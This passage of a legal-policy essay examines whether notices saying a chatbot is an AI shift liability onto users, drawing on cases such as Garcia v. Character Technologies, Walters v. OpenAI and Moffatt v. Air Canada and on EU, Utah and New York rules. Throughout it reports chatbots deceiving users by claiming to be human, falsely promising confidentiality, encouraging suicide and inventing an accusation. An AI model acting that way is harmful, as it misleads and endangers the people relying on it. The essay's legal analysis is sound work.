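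Critics can also ask why the right to disclosure should cover only whether the speaker is an AI. A borrower has at least as much interest in learning that a caller earns commission as in learning that it is a machine. In the political chatbot experiment, only the notice about the chatbot's purpose made people harder to persuade. Supporters of a disclosure duty can accept this and call for both notices.

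A duty to disclose also makes deception easier to punish. Consumer protection laws already forbid companies to deceive customers, but deception is hard to prove. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, accusing it of, among other things, misleading users into thinking its chatbots were real people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her case go ahead and explained that a deception claim resembling fraud must set out exactly what the company said or left out, when, and how this misled the victim. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, a regulator only has to show that the notice was missing or inadequate.

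A rule that is easy for regulators to check is also easy for companies to satisfy. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" carried two AI labels while it told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. Fraudsters will ignore the duty to disclose, and the main difficulty is finding them.

Another argument for mandatory disclosure is that an honest lender may otherwise lose business to one that hides its bots, because disclosure can reduce sales. A duty on everyone removes that advantage if regulators enforce it. Suppose hiding the bot raises the chance of a sale from 2% to 10%, and each sale earns $50. Concealment then earns an extra $4 per call on average. If the fine is $2,500 per undisclosed call, concealment stops being profitable once regulators catch one call in 625. If they catch fewer, the duty puts only the companies that obey it at a disadvantage.

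Companies that employ people could instead advertise that they do. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their quality, the best ones will do so, and buyers can assume the worst of those who stay silent. Customers could likewise assume that any caller who doesn't claim to be human is a bot. This works only if bots can't claim to be human, so it requires a ban on false claims, like Washington's, but not a label on every chatbot. It also relies on people noticing that a caller hasn't claimed to be human, which is harder than hearing a disclosure.

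### The argument that notices shift responsibility

Critics point out that a notice costs little, while making a chatbot safe takes testing, staff and sometimes the removal of features that users like. Suppose a service earns $20 from each of 1,000 users, and one of them will suffer $50,000 in harm unless the company spends $15,000 on a safety improvement. If the company would have to pay for the harm, it buys the improvement and keeps $5,000. If a notice protects it from the claim, it can skip the improvement and keep the full $20,000, while the user bears the loss.

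The lender's lost sales show that notices can be expensive. But they cost companies least where users already know they are talking to an AI, as most users of companion services do. Some of the worst reported harms have occurred on those services.

The example also assumes that a court would treat a user who had read the notice as having accepted the risk. American courts that recognise this defence generally ask whether the injured person knew of the particular danger and chose to face it. The notice "You are talking to an AI" does not identify a danger. Browning (2026) describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot that had encouraged him to do it. A user can know that Eliza is an AI without knowing that it might encourage suicide. A disclaimer that the chatbot makes mistakes comes a little closer to identifying that danger. A warning that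 it may encourage suicide would identify the danger, but the company would then have to explain why it was still offering the product.

Critics also claim that notices take the place of safety rules. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against disclosure in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, which they later expanded into a book. Using examples such as loans, medical consent and privacy policies, they argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice, understand and use it. In their view, at least one of these steps nearly always fails. They add that disclosure rules can do harm, because they help companies defend themselves in court and let lawmakers feel they have dealt with a problem.

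An AI identity notice avoids one failure of mandated disclosure that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, because a single sentence can't overload people as a privacy policy does. But the notice is still subject to what they call accumulation, in which each notice is manageable but people meet too many to attend to them all.

Another law professor, Richard Craswell, replied in 2013 that some disclosure rules are meant to change what sellers offer, which can happen even if few customers read the notice. A lender that has to announce its bots might improve its loans or hire more people. It might also make the bots more appealing, as the freight company did with a more natural voice.

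The new companion chatbot laws are evidence against the claim that notices displace safety rules. All twelve also require procedures for users in crisis. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company usually cannot offer the chatbot in the state without these procedures. Connecticut bans offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when users keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources. Still, nobody knows how strict these laws would have been without the notices.

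### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure may also change how the discloser behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated the value of the coins with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest stayed hidden, and about $24 when they knew it would be disclosed.

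The students who learned of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their estimates were about a dollar higher than those of students who weren't told about it, and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, and that some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

The advisers had disclosed a conflict of interest, which is closer to an intent disclosure than to an AI label. A chatbot probably feels no guilt that a notice could relieve, though the people who write its instructions do. The second explanation carries over more easily, because a company that trains a sales bot to maximise purchases could unintentionally end up with one that pushes harder to overcome the customer's caution.

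Cain and colleagues reported similar results in new experiments in 2011, but other work shows that the effect depends on the advisers' situation. In a 2009 experiment, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could penalise their advisers. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could choose to avoid a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore protect people better when companies remain liable for the advice.

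### Notices as a defence in court

In May 2025, a Georgia judge counted ChatGPT's disclaimers in OpenAI's favour when ruling against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued the company for defamation. ChatGPT had falsely accused Walters of embezzlement when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked it to summarise a lawsuit. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl had seen disclaimers saying that some of ChatGPT's information might be incorrect.

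Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's main reasoning. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce pure fiction, and he had received repeated warnings, so a reasonable user in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it. The judge also mentioned the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors when finding that the company had not acted with "actual malice" (knowing that the statement was false, or recklessly ignoring that possibility).

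Walters lost partly because of the disclaimers, but also because he failed to show that OpenAI was at fault and admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Riehl was suspicious from the start and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so he learned nothing new from the disclaimers. A judge might not say the same of a first-time user who had seen only a line of small print under the chat window.

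The case also shows that a disclaimer can affect people who never saw it. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand the statement, so the warnings shown to Riehl weakened Walters's claim. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there will be nothing left to litigate. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers it an open question whether courts will keep giving disclaimers this weight as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. A standing warning will be a weaker defence if it becomes reasonable to believe a chatbot.

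A Canadian tribunal has held a company responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions a "remarkable submission" and found no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

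The tribunal noted that both sides implicitly accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with a human. He therefore already knew what a label would have told him, but it was still reasonable for him to rely on the answer. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. A company that prints "check this answer before you book" beside the chatbot's reply could argue that its case is different.

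### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

Garcia's complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) accused AI developers of giving their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. Her son had mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, and felt he had fallen in love with her. He had also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist. According to the complaint, many characters insisted they were real people when asked.

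In October 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that the app displayed a message above its chats reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. He also reported that Sewell knew "Dany" was not a real person. Garcia's lawyers alleged that he was too young to understand this. The dispute would have been central to the deception claim at trial.

The 2025 ruling did not resolve this question, because at that stage the judge, Anne Conway, had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her order doesn't discuss the app's own notices. She allowed the deception claim to proceed because the complaint alleged that characters claimed to be real and that Sewell believed them, though it didn't specifically allege that he thought the therapist character was licensed.

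Several other claims would stand even if he had known that Dany was an AI. Garcia alleged that the app was defective because it didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. A label would not have fixed the first two faults, and would have done little about the third if the imitation affects even people who know they are talking to an AI.

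Of Garcia's claims, a notice could most easily defeat the claim that the company failed to warn people about the app. Judge Conway explained that such a claim fails in Florida if the person didn't read the warning label or already knew the risks. A company could therefore argue that users who read its notice knew the risks, and that other warnings would not have helped those who didn't read it. But a user can know that a character is fictional without knowing that it may harm a child's mental health, and Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

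Character.AI has presented notices as a safety measure. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Futurism that the company had added "updated prominent disclaimers", parental tools and a separate model for under-18s. In its terms of service, as recorded by ConductAtlas, the company states that the chatbot is not a real person and instructs users, "Treat everything it says as fiction". This instruction can't help users judge which answers to trust, because anyone who followed it would disregard a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line as readily as its declaration of love.

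Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) describes therapy chatbots that promised confidentiality, although the providers' terms let them use the conversations for purposes such as marketing. In a separate suit, the Kentucky Attorney General cites a page in Character.AI's help centre for users who wonder whether they are talking to a real person. If the company knew that its notice had left users confused, it would have a harder time arguing that the notice had informed them.

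Garcia's case may never produce a verdict on these questions. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits.

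Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, so a court may never rule on its notices. One of the company's chatbots had told a tester posing as a patient that anything shared would stay "just between you and me", but in late November *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) described plans to auction the company's models and users' private conversations.

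The suits against OpenAI may provide a better test. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, counted seven filed together in November 2025, along with others, including one by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him more than a hundred times to crisis resources and people he trusted. NBC News reported that the company also cited its terms of use, under which users agree to use ChatGPT at their sole risk and not to rely on it as their only source of facts. This is very close to the defence critics fear, though it rests on a contract rather than a legally required notice.

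As of February, Calvert considered it unsettled whether a chatbot is a product, which determines whether the strictest liability rules apply. Calvert also considered it unsettled whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. If the Constitution does protect it, most of these claims could fail regardless of what notice the user saw.

### Laws that limit what a notice excuses

Under Recital 137 of the EU AI Act, compliance with the Act's transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that using the system is lawful. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that an employer that tells staff about an emotion recognition system may still be breaking the Act's ban on using such systems at work. It adds that EU consumer law continues to apply, so a company can still be in breach if its labelled chatbot misleads customers about a product's main characteristics.

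The recital addresses whether the company has obeyed the law, not who pays when someone gets hurt. A court could find that a company had no right to rely on its label and still reduce an injured user's damages because the user ignored a clear warning.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further on compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The directive's recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A court can still reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

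Utah offers companies a narrow safe harbour for disclosure. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to say that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice. The state will not take enforcement action against a breach of these duties if the AI clearly discloses what it is at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) presents disclosure at the start and disclosure throughout as alternatives, but the statute joins them with "and", so an opening notice alone is not enough.

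The safe harbour protects a company only against the charge of failing to disclose. The same chapter preserves every other legal remedy and bars a company from defending itself against other consumer protection charges by saying that the AI made the statement. The outcome is less clear if a chatbot carries a permanent banner but tells a customer that it is human. The company could argue that the banner disclosed the truth throughout, and the state could reply that the disclosure wasn't clear because the chatbot contradicted it.

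Utah also provides some evidence for the critics' claim that disclosure rules tend to favour companies. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the original law required licensed businesses to disclose their use of AI at the start of every customer interaction, until lawmakers narrowed the duty in 2025. But the state's separate law on mental health chatbots offers a defence to companies that adopt and follow a detailed safety policy, which gives them a reason to do more than display a notice.

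Two New York bills would prevent companies from using a notice to avoid liability. One would stop a company from disclaiming liability for false or harmful chatbot information that costs a customer money or causes other demonstrable harm, unless the company substantially puts things right within 30 days. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a company could not avoid liability "merely by notifying consumers that they are interacting with a non-human chatbot ...". If this bill became law, someone in Moffatt's position could rely on a statute.

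The other bill, S7263, would make companies liable for chatbots that give advice reserved to licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Its text, published by the New York State Legislature, contains nearly the same sentence about notices. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* emphasises that users could sue without waiting for a regulator. PPC Land's *New York’s chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* reports that the bill had reached the Senate floor. The word "merely" in both bills leaves room for a company to argue that a notice and the user's own carelessness together should reduce what it pays.

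New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go further. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that the bill would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. The article EPIC summarises describes this as strict liability, which means an injured person need not prove negligence. The bill was introduced on 5 October 2026, passed its first committee on 19 October and went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would settle by statute one of the questions Calvert lists.

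Notices still matter under strict liability. Florida, like many states, follows the Second Restatement, an influential 1965 summary of American tort law. Under one of its comments, a product with a warning is not defective if it is safe when people follow the warning. Under its 1998 successor, which rejects that rule, companies are expected to adopt a reasonable safer design even if they could warn instead. A company defending a companion chatbot would prefer the older rule.

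Strict liability, unlike notices, can also shut down a service that does more good than harm. Suppose that no safety improvement could have prevented the $50,000 harm in the earlier example, and that the service was worth $100 to each of its 1,000 users. The company would earn $20,000, owe $50,000 and close, so users would lose $100,000 of benefits to avoid $50,000 of harm. Whether strict liability improves on notices therefore depends largely on whether companies can make chatbots safer at a reasonable price. That seems likely for age checks, but less so for subtle errors in advice.

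### Whom people blame

A jury may treat a notice as a defence even if no statute does. In a 1998 paper, *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, Kenneth Laughery and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for accidents with consumer products. When a product had a good warning, participants assigned less responsibility to the manufacturer and more to the injured user.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with an AI label. The nearest evidence is mixed. Mozafari and colleagues found that people thought better of an agent that had failed them once they learned it was a chatbot, though they weren't deciding who should pay. In the political experiment, telling people the chatbot's purpose made them more willing to penalise its sponsor, but labelling it as AI did not. A notice may therefore increase blame if it reveals something that reflects badly on the company.

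A small shift in blame can determine whether a user recovers any damages. Since 2023, Florida has barred people from recovering anything in most negligence cases if they were more than half at fault. Otherwise, their damages are reduced by their share of the fault. If a jury values an injury at $1 million and finds the user 40% at fault, the user receives $600,000. If an AI disclosure notice persuades the jury to raise that share to 55%, the user receives nothing.

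Researchers could measure this shift by giving mock jurors the same account of a chatbot that harmed someone, with either no notice, an AI label, a disclaimer about errors or a warning about the specific danger. In half the accounts, the chatbot would also tell the user that it was real. If an AI label moved blame onto the user even in those accounts, legislators would have good reason to add a clause like New York's to every disclosure law.
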